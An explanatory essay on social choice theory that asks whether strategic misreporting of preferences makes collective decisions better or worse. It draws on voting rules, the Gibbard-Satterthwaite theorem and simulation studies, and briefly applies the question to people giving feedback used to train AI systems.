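# Does strategic misreporting of preferences make collective decisions worse or better?

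## Strategic reporting and how collective outcomes are judged

Many groups make decisions by asking their members what they prefer and applying an aggregation rule, a fixed procedure that turns the individual reports into one result, such as an elected president or a new hire. A report is sincere if the ballot, ranking or rating matches the person's own preferences. Strategic reporting, or misreporting, means stating different preferences in order to get a result one prefers. In the American presidential election of 2000, for example, many voters who ranked the third-party candidate Ralph Nader first voted for their second choice, typically Al Gore, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. Researchers disagree about whether misreporting leaves the group as a whole worse or better off.

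The intention to change the result separates strategic reporting from honest error. A voter who misreads the ballot and marks the wrong name also misreports her preferences, but by accident. A voter who backs a candidate because of a false belief about his record reports sincerely, because she does prefer him. Strategic reporting also differs from fraud, which breaks the rules about who may vote, how often, or how officials count the ballots. A strategic ballot is a single valid ballot from someone entitled to cast it, and it looks the same as a sincere one.

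Control over the agenda also falls outside the definition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters choose among four candidates in a series of head-to-head votes. All three vote honestly, but by choosing the order of the votes, a moderator gets a candidate elected whom they all like less than one of the others. Much of the technical literature calls strategic reporting "manipulation", but Conitzer and Walsh note in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that they use the word as a technical term, and that one may doubt whether such voting is always manipulative in the ordinary sense.

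### Three rules and a hundred voters

Under plurality, each voter names one option, and the option named most often wins. Under the Borda count, voters rank the options, and each rank earns a fixed number of points. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second earns 1 and last earns 0. The option with the highest total wins. Under approval voting, each voter approves as many options as she likes, and the option with the most approvals wins.

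An invented electorate, the hundred-voter example, shows how far these rules can diverge even when everyone is honest.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 25 | B | A | C |
| 40 | C | B | A |

When everyone votes sincerely, plurality elects C, with 40 votes to 35 for A and 25 for B, while Borda elects B, with 125 points to 95 for A and 80 for C. B gets 35 points from the first group, 50 from the second and 40 from the third.

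Approval voting has no single sincere result here. In *Voting methods*, Green-Armytage counts an approval ballot as insincere only if the voter approves one option but not another that she likes at least as much, though he is not entirely convinced by this definition. By that test, a voter who ranks A over B over C can sincerely approve A alone or both A and B. If all hundred voters approve only their favourites, C wins with 40. If all approve their top two, B wins with 100. If only B's 25 supporters add their second choice, A wins with 60. Anyone arguing that misreporting helps or hurts under approval voting therefore has to say first how many options honest voters would have approved.

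### Yardsticks

Judging whether a result is better or worse requires a standard, and the literature uses several. The oldest is based on head-to-head majorities. A Condorcet winner beats every other option in head-to-head majority comparisons, and a Condorcet loser loses to every other option. In the hundred-voter example, B beats A by 65 to 35 and C by 60 to 40, while A beats C by 60 to 40. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, and C, which honest plurality voting elects, is the Condorcet loser. Researchers compare voting rules by their Condorcet efficiency, which is how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Sometimes there isn't one. For example, if three voters rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

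A second standard is the sum of the voters' utilities, which are numbers for how much each person values an option. Utilitarian efficiency is how often a rule elects the option with the highest sum. Rankings alone do not determine which option that is. Suppose every voter values her favourite at 10 and her last choice at 0. B has the highest sum if second choices are worth 5, but C has the highest and B the lowest if they are worth 1. The winner changes at exactly 2, where all three options tie at 400. The standard also assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's, which many economists would dispute.

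Average rank is an option's mean position in the voters' true rankings, so calculating it requires no utilities. Measuring the welfare of the worst-off voter takes even less arithmetic, because it depends only on how bad the result is for the voter who likes it least.

| Yardstick | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head wins | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility sum, second choice worth 5 | 475 | 625 | 400 |
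| Utility sum, second choice worth 1 | 375 | 325 | 400 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.05 | 1.75 | 2.20 |
| Voters left with their last choice | 40 | 0 | 60 |

B does well on nearly every line, but that result is specific to this electorate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the dispute between Condorcet's and Borda's standards to the eighteenth century and describes it as still unsettled.

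The standard used to judge outcomes can also determine in advance whether misreporting can improve them. Green-Armytage (2013) notes in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* that the Borda count is equivalent to giving an option one point for every rival ranked above it on each ballot and electing the option with the fewest points. Honest Borda voting therefore always elects the option with the best average rank, and misreporting can never improve the outcome by that standard. The same is true of a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner from honest ballots when outcomes are judged by Condorcet's standard. When a rule is judged by the standard it already satisfies under honest voting, a finding that strategy "reduces efficiency" is partly a consequence of the definitions.

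Whether misreporting makes an outcome worse depends as much on the baseline as on the standard used to judge outcomes. The baseline is the result that honest reports would have produced under the same rule. Conitzer and Walsh raise the possibility that when plurality voters desert a candidate with poor chances, they merely elect the candidate who would have won a runoff between the top two with honest ballots. That comparison is relevant to choosing a rule, but whether the desertion did any harm under plurality depends on who would have won an honest plurality vote.

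### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem proves

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the central result about incentives to misreport in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. Take any rule that always picks exactly one winner from three or more options and lets voters hold any ranking whatever. As Conitzer and Walsh state the theorem, at least one of three things must then be true:

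- one fixed voter's favourite wins every time;
- some option can never win, whatever the ballots;
- for some set of preferences, at least one voter gets a result she prefers by misreporting.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Few groups would accept a dictator or a candidate who cannot win, so ordinary voting rules are not strategyproof.

In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a more general theorem about game forms, which are games without utilities attached to their outcomes. He showed that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other players do. The theorem does not require ballots to be rankings, so it also applies to approval votes and numerical ratings.

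Dropping an assumption can make strategyproof rules available, but strategyproofness is only loosely related to good results. One approach is to use chance. If officials draw a single ballot at random and elect its first choice, no voter can gain by lying. In the hundred-voter example, this lottery elects C, the Condorcet loser, with probability 40 per cent, and B with probability 25 per cent. Another approach is to restrict preferences so that the options lie along a line, as parties do from left to right, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite on either side. The hundred voters fit this pattern if the options are ordered A, B, C. A rule that orders voters by their favourites and elects the middle voter's favourite would then elect B. A supporter of C who pretends to favour something else can only leave the middle where it is or move it towards A, which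 she likes least. Conitzer and Walsh note that this rule is strategyproof and always elects the Condorcet winner, but also that nobody can make preferences fit a line when they do not.

The theorem proves that opportunities to gain by misreporting exist, but not how often they arise. In the hundred-voter example, C leads the honest plurality count by five votes, so no single voter is pivotal, meaning able to change the result by changing her own report. Only a group could do so. Green-Armytage used computer simulations to estimate how often a group could gain by misreporting together, and found Borda, approval and numerical rating among the most vulnerable rules. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places, was the least vulnerable. These estimates count opportunities for a group to gain, which do not necessarily mean losses for other voters.

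A Borda election from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the gap. Five voters rank four options, relabelled here P, Q, R and S, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. On honest ballots Q wins with 10 points to P's 9. One voter, who truly ranks P over Q over R over S, instead reports P over R over S over Q. Q drops to 8 points and P, her favourite, wins. Her misreport elected the Condorcet winner, since P beats each of the other three by 3 votes to 2 on the true rankings. But Q had the better average true rank, 2.0 against 2.2, and no voter placed Q last, while one placed P there. The theorem applies to this election but does not establish whether the misreport left the group better or worse off.

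### Compromising and burying

Two kinds of misreport recur in the literature. Compromising means ranking a less preferred but viable option above one's favourite to stop something worse. In the hundred-voter example, a voter who prefers A to B and B to C compromises if she puts B first because she fears C will win. Burying means ranking a strong rival lower than one really does to help one's favourite. The same voter buries B if she reports A over C over B. Green-Armytage explains that both carry a risk, because compromising often reduces the favourite's chances and burying often increases the chances of the option that moves up. Burying is impossible under plurality, because the rule counts only first choices.

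When voters rate options, they can misreport their ratings and still rank the options in their true order. In another five-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters grade each option from 0 to 4, and the option with the highest average wins. One voter raises her favourite from an honest 3 to a 4 and lowers the leading option from an honest 2 to a 1. Her favourite overtakes the leader, and her ballot still ranks the options in her true order.

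### Training a shared AI on many people's feedback

The same question arises for AI systems because developers train them on the judgements of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people pick the better of two answers to the same request or rate single answers on a scale. Developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer, so that the answers people preferred tend to get higher scores. They then train the AI system to produce answers with high scores. When people disagree, fitting one reward model to everybody's judgements combines those judgements, much as an aggregation rule combines ballots. A shared system's principals are the people whose preferences it should serve, and the aggregate target is the behaviour that training would aim at if every principal reported honestly. A principal who wants the system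 to favour her preferences could underrate an answer she quite likes, or give her second choice the lowest rating. If enough principals do so, training may aim at something other than the aggregate target.

### Three views

On one view, misreporting damages collective choices because false reports may lead to a result that few people want. Conitzer and Walsh describe a candidate whom much of the electorate likes but who loses because everybody expects him to lose. Since the ballots hide his support, nobody finds out afterwards how popular he was. The opposing view is that misreporting often improves the result, because it lets people act on how strongly they care, which a plain ranking doesn't show. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, simulated Borda elections and found higher utilitarian efficiency when voters maximised their expected utility than when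 they voted sincerely. A third view is that misreporting mainly harms people who report honestly. Conitzer and Walsh also raise this concern, since less informed voters may cast less effective votes than those who know how to vote strategically.

The views differ partly in the standard they use to judge outcomes. In the hundred-voter example, replacing C with B is an improvement by Condorcet's standard, but it lowers the sum of utilities if second choices are worth only 1. The views also differ over what people know, since the unlucky popular candidate loses only because voters share a mistaken expectation about one another. The third view differs from the other two on whether a single total for the group is the right measure, because the sum of utilities can rise while the people who reported honestly end up worse off.

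## The view that misreporting damages collective choices

Groups usually choose an aggregation rule for what it does with honest reports. A committee might adopt the Borda count, for instance, because it elects the option with the best average rank. Once members misreport, that reason no longer applies, because Borda then elects the option with the best average rank on the ballots, which the members may not like much. Barberà (2011), in *Strategyproof Social Choice*, wrote that a rule that always picks an efficient option from truthful reports "may end up recommending an inefficient alternative after voters distort their preferences". An option is inefficient if switching to another would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Green-Armytage (2023), in *A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis*, summarizes the worry as "garbage in, garbage out".

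In *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*, Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016) quote Barberà's passage and add that the view has proved difficult to establish formally. People misreport for their own benefit, so a changed result normally leaves some voters better off and others worse off. Whether the group has lost depends on how one weighs those gains and losses. Barberà's argument therefore shows that the rule's guarantee no longer holds, but not how often the result is worse. Some rules keep part of the guarantee. Baharad and Neeman (2006), in *Robustness against inefficient manipulation*, identified a family of points-based rules that resist group misreporting of the kind that leads to inefficient results.

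### A game of skill

Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, made the classic complaint about committees that decide by a series of head-to-head votes, in a pamphlet for his colleagues, *A Method of Taking Votes on More than Two Issues* (1876). A member whose favourite is not in the current pair can vote for the option he prefers, or for whichever helps his favourite later. Dodgson thought the second practice made an election "more of a game of skill than a real test" of what the electors wanted. Since he wanted the majority to prevail rather than the most skilful, he published the winning technique for everybody to know. A member who wants neither option votes against the more popular one. This may make a Condorcet winner lose a vote it would otherwise have won and create a cycle, which gives the member's favourite another chance.

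The technique works in the hundred-voter example, where B beats both A and C when everyone votes honestly. If 11 of A's 35 supporters vote for C against B, C wins that contest by 51 to 49. B still beats A and A still beats C, so no option beats both of the others, and the outcome is open again.

Now suppose all three camps follow Dodgson's advice. A's supporters vote for C over B, C's supporters vote for A over B, and B's supporters vote for C over A. C, the Condorcet loser under honest voting, beats B by 75 to 25 and A by 65 to 35. All 60 voters who like C least have voted for it once because they guessed wrongly about one another. If A's supporters had voted honestly, C would have lost to B.

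Dodgson did not think anyone could prevent strategic voting. He proposed a preliminary vote on paper, because electors who do not know how the others are voting have less reason to misreport their preferences. He hoped this would give "a more trustworthy estimate" of real opinion. He also accepted that the colleagues who voted strategically considered it honourable.

### Effort and lost information

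Strategising also takes work, because voters spend time finding out how others will vote, calculating their best ballot and coordinating with allies. The group loses this time even if everybody is equally good at strategising and the result stays the same. Conitzer and Walsh compare strategising to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off when all do it.

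The revelation principle, a theorem, suggests that the effort of strategising is unnecessary in principle. If a rule gives good results in equilibrium when people strategise, a designer could build a second rule that asks for their true preferences and carries out their strategies for them. The results would be the same, and nobody would expect to gain by lying. Conitzer and Walsh point out that this guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, because honesty is best only on average, given what a voter believes about the others. The argument also assumes that people can work out their best strategies. When they can't, a manipulable rule sometimes does better than any truthful one.

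The loss of information is harder to repair. If A's 35 supporters in the hundred-voter example switch to B under plurality, B wins by 60 to 40 and A gets no votes. If B's 25 supporters switch to A instead, A wins by 60 to 40 and B, the Condorcet winner, gets no votes. Either published result looks like a two-way contest, and nobody can tell from it whether the group passed over a more popular option.

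Misreporting can damage collective choices even when it improves the immediate result. In an instant-runoff example from Green-Armytage, 35 of 100 voters abandon their favourite, which elects the Condorcet winner, but the ballots no longer show how much support their favourite had. He argues that this can make it harder for a new party to challenge an established one. Conitzer and Walsh describe a case in which every voter knows that an option is popular, but it loses because nobody knows that the others know.

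*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) extends the argument to politicians' behaviour. If plurality voters habitually abandon third parties, the two main parties face less competition and have less reason to perform well. Simulations of single elections leave out such long-run harm, so the evidence below neither supports nor undermines this part of the case.

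### Simulated panels with one manipulator

*Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022) provides the most direct support for the view. The researchers simulated small panels choosing among candidates, first with everyone voting honestly and then with one member who knew all the other ballots and cast whichever ballot gave them the best result. That much knowledge is implausible in a national election, but, as they note, a member of a hiring panel could get it by asking colleagues how they plan to rank the candidates.

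They tested 15 scoring rules, which give each position on a ballot a fixed number of points, using nine models of how preferences are distributed. In the main runs, ten voters chose among 3 to 100 candidates, and they averaged each result over 10,000 simulated elections. They measured welfare by the winner's average rank, by its rank on the ballot of the voter who liked it least, and by a product of the voters' Borda scores that balances the two.

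Welfare usually fell, and it fell most under rules that heavily penalise low ranks. To show why, the table compares the points from an honest ballot with those from one that moves the second choice to last place, using five options and four of the rules studied.

| Rule | Points from first to last place | Favourite's lead over second choice, honest ballot | Lead after burying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
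| Top-heavy | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Borda | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Bottom-heavy | 15, 14, 12, 8, 0 | 1 | 15 |

Burying multiplies the favourite's lead by 15 under the bottom-heavy rule, by 4 under Borda, and by slightly less than 2 under the top-heavy rule. A bottom-heavy rule is attractive when voters are honest because it protects them from getting an option they hate, but that protection also gives one dishonest voter something close to a veto. In a test based on figure-skating judges' rankings, one manipulator in a panel of 100 could still force a poor result under bottom-heavy rules, while under Borda this was no longer possible once the panel reached about 50.

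Plurality was one of the few rules under which misreporting consistently raised welfare. This may be because the only useful lie under plurality is to vote for a contender instead of a favourite who cannot win, which adds some information about second choices that the rule otherwise ignores. Even after this gain, plurality usually had the lowest welfare of all the rules, though it did well where voters largely agreed, as in the skating data.

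Some of the losses, such as Borda's in average rank, follow from the definitions. But Ianovski and colleagues found that in most settings the best rule for honest voters was not the best when a manipulator was present. This supports the argument about why groups choose rules, since a panel that picks its rule by studying honest ballots will often pick the wrong one if even one member misreports.

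### When only one side is strategic

In these simulations nobody responds to the manipulator, but a model of American-style primaries suggests that such responses matter a great deal. In an open primary, people outside a party can help choose its candidate. So supporters of party B can vote in party A's primary for its most extreme candidate, who should be easier to beat in the general election.

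Chen and Yang (2002), in *Strategic Voting in Open Primaries*, modelled this with voters and candidates on a single left-right line. As Ianovski and colleagues summarise the results, welfare was lowest when only party B's supporters were strategic, higher when everybody voted honestly, and highest when everybody was strategic. Party A's supporters had reason to answer the raid by uniting behind a more moderate candidate than they would otherwise have chosen, which benefited voters generally. Chen and Yang themselves conclude more cautiously that strategic voting can sometimes improve welfare, depending on the size of the party, the turnout of outsiders, the candidates' positions and the share of strategic voters.

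If the model is right, misreporting does unusual damage when one person manipulates and the rest of the panel is honest, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from simulations of that arrangement to a group in which everyone strategises. How often primary voters behave as the model assumes is a separate question. In *Crashing the Party*, Cherry and Kroll (2003) found generally low rates of strategic voting in laboratory primaries, with higher rates in more open formats.

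### Opportunities to manipulate and actual harm

People who think misreporting is damaging often cite figures on how easily voters can manipulate a rule. Green-Armytage and colleagues produced some of the most thorough figures, covering 54 rules in three-candidate elections. Their largest data set consisted of 126,637 artificial elections derived from German surveys between 1977 and 2008 in which people rated politicians. For each rule, they calculated the share of elections in which no group of voters could change their votes to get a result they all preferred. They also calculated each rule's utilitarian efficiency with honest voters, treating the survey ratings as utilities.

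| Rule | Elections no group could manipulate (%) | Utilitarian efficiency, honest votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rating | 18 | 100 |
| Borda | 62 | 95 |
| Approval | 72 | 95 |
| Plurality | 77 | 90 |
| Instant-runoff | 98 | 94 |
| Random ballot | 100 | 52 |

Numerical rating illustrates the worry about dishonest inputs. It is perfectly efficient when ratings are treated as utilities, but some group could gain by misreporting in 82 per cent of the elections. However, a rule can resist manipulation with little loss of efficiency. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise uses instant-runoff, resisted manipulation in 98 per cent of elections and had 95 per cent efficiency.

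The first column counts only opportunities for manipulation, and the second is calculated as if everyone were honest, so neither measures harm. Green-Armytage and colleagues say that how often manipulation happens and how much it reduces welfare are separate, harder questions. Other things being equal, they expect rules with more opportunities for manipulation to have more of it and larger welfare losses.

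An opportunity to manipulate an election may also be an opportunity to improve the result. Under plurality and Borda, a majority that votes together can elect any option it likes, so an election counts as manipulable whenever honest voting elects an option that loses head-to-head to another. In the hundred-voter example under plurality, the 60 voters who prefer B to C can replace C, the Condorcet loser, with B, the Condorcet winner. The measure counts this the same way as a minority overturning a popular choice.

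A newer measure has the same limitation. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) ask how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would get her a result as good as her best lie. In the five-voter Borda election described earlier, P trailed Q by 9 points to 10 before one voter buried Q. One extra copy of her honest ballot would have produced a tie at 12, and a second would have put P ahead by 15 to 14, so her lie was worth about two extra votes. This measures her incentive to misreport, but not what the other four voters lost.

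### A small coalition in Dublin West

Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, estimated the loss from misreporting. They applied the Borda count to ballots from the Dublin West constituency in the 2002 Irish election, which had nine candidates. Ten manipulators wanted a particular candidate to win, while between 100 and 1,000 other voters voted honestly. The manipulators did not know the other ballots, so they planned their votes using a statistical model fitted to 3,000 of the real ones, as a coalition with good polling might.

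The coalition often succeeded when its candidate was already first or second in expected popularity, especially in the smaller electorates. But the honest voters lost little. Their average loss, measured by the Borda points they gave the winner, peaked at just over 3 per cent, with 100 honest voters, and shrank quickly as the electorate grew.

These averages include the elections in which the coalition failed. In the worst of the artificial electorates, the coalition changed the result in its favour 68 per cent of the time and the average loss was 4 per cent, or roughly 6 per cent per success. That is still a modest loss for a coalition of nearly a tenth of the voters.

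The losses are small because a coalition can only close a limited gap. With nine candidates, a Borda ballot can give the coalition's candidate 8 points and the leading rival none, so ten ballots shift the difference by at most 80 points. The coalition's candidate can win only if they are within 80 points of the honest voters' winner. With 100 honest voters, the average candidate has 400 points and the winner has at least that many, so the loss is below 20 per cent; with 1,000 honest voters, it is below 2 per cent. Ten voters cannot make up the gap for a candidate whom most people dislike, and the manipulations that succeed tend to favour candidates with broad support.

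The study probably overstates the harm from misreporting in one respect. Lu and colleagues compared each result with an election in which the ten manipulators did not vote, so the loss figures include some cases in which ten honest supporters of the same candidate would also have changed the winner.

The study is only partly reassuring, though. Average Borda points can hide a bad result for a minority, and the maximum loss rises with the size of the coalition. A hundred manipulators facing a hundred honest voters could overturn a lead of up to 800 points, the largest possible. The study also included only one coalition. If several large camps bury one another's favourites, the winner may be a candidate who would not have come close to winning on honest ballots.

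## The view that misreporting often improves collective choices

In the hundred-voter example, honest plurality voting elects C, although 60 voters like C least. Those 60 can prevent this by compromising. C has 40 votes and B has 25, so if 16 of A's 35 supporters vote for B, the Condorcet winner, B wins with 41. Alternatively, A wins if six of B's supporters vote for A.

However, if all of A's supporters vote for B while all of B's supporters vote for A, B gets 35 votes, A gets 25, and C wins again with 40. Switches in opposite directions cancel out, so misreporting can repair a bad plurality result only if most of the switchers go the same way.

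Polls could help supporters of A and B coordinate against C, as laboratory elections suggest, but they might lead those voters to settle on the wrong candidate. In a poll of first choices, A would trail C by less than B would. B's supporters would then have more reason to switch than A's, and A would probably win. A majority prefers A to C, but a larger majority prefers B to A.

### How strength of feeling affects votes

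How much B's supporters like A affects both whether they switch to A and whether electing A instead of C raises the sum of utilities. The philosopher Aki Lehtinen has based a defence of strategic voting on this connection.

In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, Lehtinen (2008) uses a standard formula for a voter's expected gain from voting for a candidate. For each rival, the voter multiplies the chance that her vote makes or breaks a tie for first place between the two candidates by the difference in their utility to her, then adds up the results. Under plurality, she votes for the candidate with the highest total.

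Suppose a voter values B at 10 and C at 0, and a tie between A and B is too unlikely to matter. If she values A at 5, she votes for A instead of B when a tie between A and C is more than twice as likely as a tie between B and C. If she values A at only 1, she switches only when a tie between A and C is more than ten times as likely.

If all hundred voters value their second choices at 5, electing A instead of C raises the sum of utilities from 400 to 475. If they value them at 1, it lowers the sum from 400 to 375. Voters are more willing to switch when they value their second choices more, which is also when switching raises the sum. The vote totals therefore come to reflect how strongly voters feel, even though a plurality ballot doesn't record it. Economists have made a similar argument about school admissions.

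Under the Borda count, voters can also bury, and Lehtinen models the gain and loss from each kind of misreport separately. In his simulations, 201 voters rank three candidates. Each voter sees the Borda scores that honest voting would produce, plus random error. From these she estimates the probability that her favourite will outscore her second choice (p12), that her favourite will outscore her last choice (p13), and that her second choice will outscore her last (p23).

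U1, U2 and U3 are her utilities for the three candidates, from best to worst. The closeness of a race is 1 minus twice the distance between one half and her probability that a given candidate wins it, so it is 1 if she thinks the race is even and 0 if she is certain who will win.

| Misreport | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Burying the second choice | closeness of p12 × (U1 − U2) | (1 − p13) × (1 − p23) × [p12 × (U1 − U3) + (1 − p12) × (U2 − U3)] |
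| Compromising on the second choice | closeness of p23 × (U2 − U3) | p12 × p13 × (U1 − U2) |

She misreports if the gain exceeds the loss by more than a threshold, which stands for her reluctance to vote strategically.

Lehtinen works through a voter who values the candidates at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and estimates p12 at 0.7, p13 at 0.8 and p23 at 0.7. The closeness of the race between her top two is 0.6, so burying has an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Burying backfires if it lets her last choice win, and the model puts the chance of that at 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. She would then lose 0.8 if her favourite would otherwise have won and 0.4 if her second choice would have, which averages 0.68 given her beliefs. The expected loss is therefore about 0.04 and the net gain 0.199. (Lehtinen prints 0.1824, because his calculation leaves out one factor in the loss.)

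This voter buries her second choice if the threshold is zero. At 0.25 she votes honestly, and would bury her second choice only if she valued it at less than about 0.42. Across the whole electorate, about 60 per cent of voters misreport when the threshold is zero, 10 to 12 per cent when it is 0.25, and fewer than 2 per cent when it is 0.5. Lehtinen considers 0.25 the most plausible value, judging by estimates of how common strategic voting is in real elections.

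### How strategic votes offset one another

Suppose people who rank X second like X a good deal, while people who rank Y second barely tolerate Y. The first group will often compromise on X and seldom bury it, while the second will often bury Y and seldom compromise on it. Both candidates gain some strategic votes and lose others, but X does better on balance. Lehtinen calls this counterbalancing. In one of his approval-voting simulations, about 87 per cent of the voters who ranked X second approved X as well as their favourite, but only about 12 per cent of those who ranked Y second also approved Y.

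*The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas* (Lehtinen 2007) gives a small example in which 29 voters choose first between X and Y, and then between the winner and Z. If everyone votes honestly, Y beats X by 16 to 13 and Z by 17 to 12. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the voters who rank X second value it at 0.74 on average, while those who rank Y second value it at only 0.35. When the voters act on their noisy signals, one switches from X to Y and four switch from Y to X, so X wins the first vote by 16 to 13 and then beats Z by 15 to 14. The listed utilities add up to 15.43 for X and 14.88 for Y (the paper misprints the second figure as 13.88), so strategic voting raises the total slightly.

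The four who deserted Y all got a worse result than honest voting would have given them. Two had Y as their favourite and backed X because they wrongly thought X had the better chance against Z. The other two liked X least and backed X only because they hoped Z would win the second vote, the technique Dodgson described. The group's total rose because these four voters misjudged the contest, and the people who liked X benefited.

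### Results under plurality, approval and Borda

Lehtinen simulated thousands of elections under each rule, with honest and with strategic voters, and compared the utilitarian efficiencies. He also varied how closely the strength of voters' preferences correlates with their order. When the correlation is strong, X is a well-liked second choice and almost always has the highest sum of utilities, an advantage no candidate has without the correlation.

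Strategic voting improves results most under plurality rule. *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting* (Lehtinen, 2010) reports that honest plurality voting finds the best candidate in only a third of elections when the correlation is strong. With three candidates, drawing lots would do as well. First choices in these simulations are random, so they contain almost no information about people's second choices. Ianovski and colleagues summarise the improvement under strategic voting as a rise from about 35 per cent to as much as 95 per cent.

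That improvement depends on further assumptions, though. When voters knew only how many first choices each candidate had, many deserted a seemingly hopeless favourite for someone they liked barely more than the worst candidate. These votes reflect beliefs about who can win rather than strength of feeling, and they lowered efficiency. Efficiency became very high once Lehtinen gave voters some information about how strongly others felt and let them desert their favourite only for a second choice worth at least 0.2 on their own scale from 0 to 1. That restriction seems reasonable because, as he points out, Nader won votes in 2000 even where the race between the main candidates was tight.

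Approval voting has high efficiency in these simulations, often close to 100 per cent, whether or not voters are strategic. However, this is weak evidence about misreporting. Lehtinen's honest voters approve every candidate they value above the average, and his strategic voters also consider who is likely to win. Neither group approves a candidate while leaving out one they like more, so all their ballots are sincere by the usual definition.

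Under Borda, strategic voting raised efficiency in all settings except those with both a threshold of zero and a weak correlation. The gain was slightly larger when the signals were accurate, but accuracy mattered less than Lehtinen had expected.

Utilitarian efficiency can make a small gain in welfare look large, because it does not measure how much better the best candidate is than the others. In the main simulations of the parliamentary agendas, average utility stayed between 0.51 and 0.535, so strategic voting added at most 0.025 per voter. Choosing the winner at random would give about 0.5. In large random electorates like these, the candidates do not differ much in average utility.

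### Sincerity and transparency

Some people object to strategic voting because it is dishonest, whatever its effect on the result. Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, reply that much of it is sincere. A Nader supporter who voted for Gore in 2000 wanted Gore to win, given that Nader could not. They compare this to buying beer because one cannot afford champagne. She still misreported her preferences, since she did not vote for her favourite, but she was trying to elect the person she voted for. They call this sincere manipulation, as opposed to insincere manipulation, in which a voter supports one option in order to get another.

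One example uses a rule that keeps the status quo unless another option gets more first-place votes than any of its rivals. Of four voters, two put Z first, one puts Y first, and one puts the status quo first and Z last. If everyone votes honestly, Z wins. If the supporter of the status quo votes for Y just to stop Z, Y and Z tie with two votes each and the status quo stays.

Dowding and van Hees call a rule immune to insincere manipulation if any group able to gain by misreporting could also gain by putting the option it wants at the top of its ballots. They prove that a rule is immune exactly when it satisfies top-monotonicity, which requires that the winner still win if some voters move it to the top of their ballots, however they rearrange the other options. Plurality satisfies this condition, but Borda does not, because a voter who lowers a rival on her ballot has to move up an option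 she doesn't want.

Under plurality voting, this is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. If all of A's supporters vote for B and all of B's supporters vote for A, all 60 vote for someone they would be glad to see win, but C still wins.

Lehtinen tested whether compromising, treated as sincere, and burying, treated as insincere, affect welfare differently under Borda. Strategic voting raised utilitarian efficiency at every level of correlation when voters could only compromise, but only at strong correlation when they could only bury. The case for misreporting is therefore stronger for compromising than for burying.

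Satterthwaite made five other objections to strategic voting in his doctoral thesis: it rewards voters unequally according to their skill, wastes effort, gives people a reason to hide their preferences, makes politicians' voting records harder to interpret, and makes results harder to predict. Dowding and van Hees treat all five as complaints about a lack of transparency. They blame unequal information rather than strategic voting itself, and argue that the chance to vote strategically encourages people to become better informed. A strategic voter has to understand the voting rule, work out her whole ranking and learn what other people want. They don't consider this effort wasted, because learning what others want is part of deliberating and building coalitions.

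They also point out that deception can be useful in a two-candidate race, even though nobody gains by misreporting on the ballot. Supporters of the weaker candidate can pretend that the other is certain to win, so that some of the other's supporters stay at home. They think constituents mainly need to know how a representative voted, rather than what she privately preferred. They consider unpredictability perhaps the strongest objection, and reply that it makes information even more valuable.

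These replies are less convincing than the argument about sincerity. Dowding and van Hees show that people have a reason to learn what others want, but give no evidence that they do, and anyone who doesn't remains at a disadvantage. Learning this is also harder when others have a reason to hide it. The two authors accept that the harm from inequality, inefficiency or randomness may be very great in some cases.

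### What the gains depend on

Misreporting usually lowered welfare in the simulations by Ianovski and colleagues, which differed from Lehtinen's in ways that could explain the apparent contradiction. They had a single manipulator who knew every other ballot, so no strategic votes on the other side could offset the manipulator's. They also measured welfare by ranks, which omit how strongly voters prefer one option to another, and so missed any gain from satisfying stronger preferences. Lehtinen's results apply to large groups in which many people misreport based on poor information.

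Lehtinen also tested what happens when only some groups of voters are strategic. If only X's supporters were strategic under plurality, they made X less likely to win and so mostly hurt themselves. To his surprise, approval voting was more fragile. If only Z's supporters were strategic, they gave X far fewer second approvals, while everyone else approved two candidates as readily as before. Z then won almost every time, which left the other voters worse off. When he picked two of the six groups at random to be strategic, strategic voting still helped on average. Borda also held up fairly well, because voters with the same ranking sometimes have reason to raise their second choice and sometimes to lower it.

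A more serious weakness is that his voters assume everyone else will vote honestly. The voter in the worked Borda case thinks burying is safe because her last choice would probably do badly on honest ballots. But if supporters of her second choice are burying her favourite in the same way, her last choice is stronger than she thinks. If she realised this and lowered both p13 and p23 to 0.4, the expected loss from burying would rise to 0.245, just above the gain of 0.24, and she would vote honestly. Lehtinen acknowledges that voters would predict the scores better if they knew how strongly others felt and how they intended to vote. He leaves this knowledge out of the Borda model to keep it manageable, so the results do not show what happens when voters anticipate one another.

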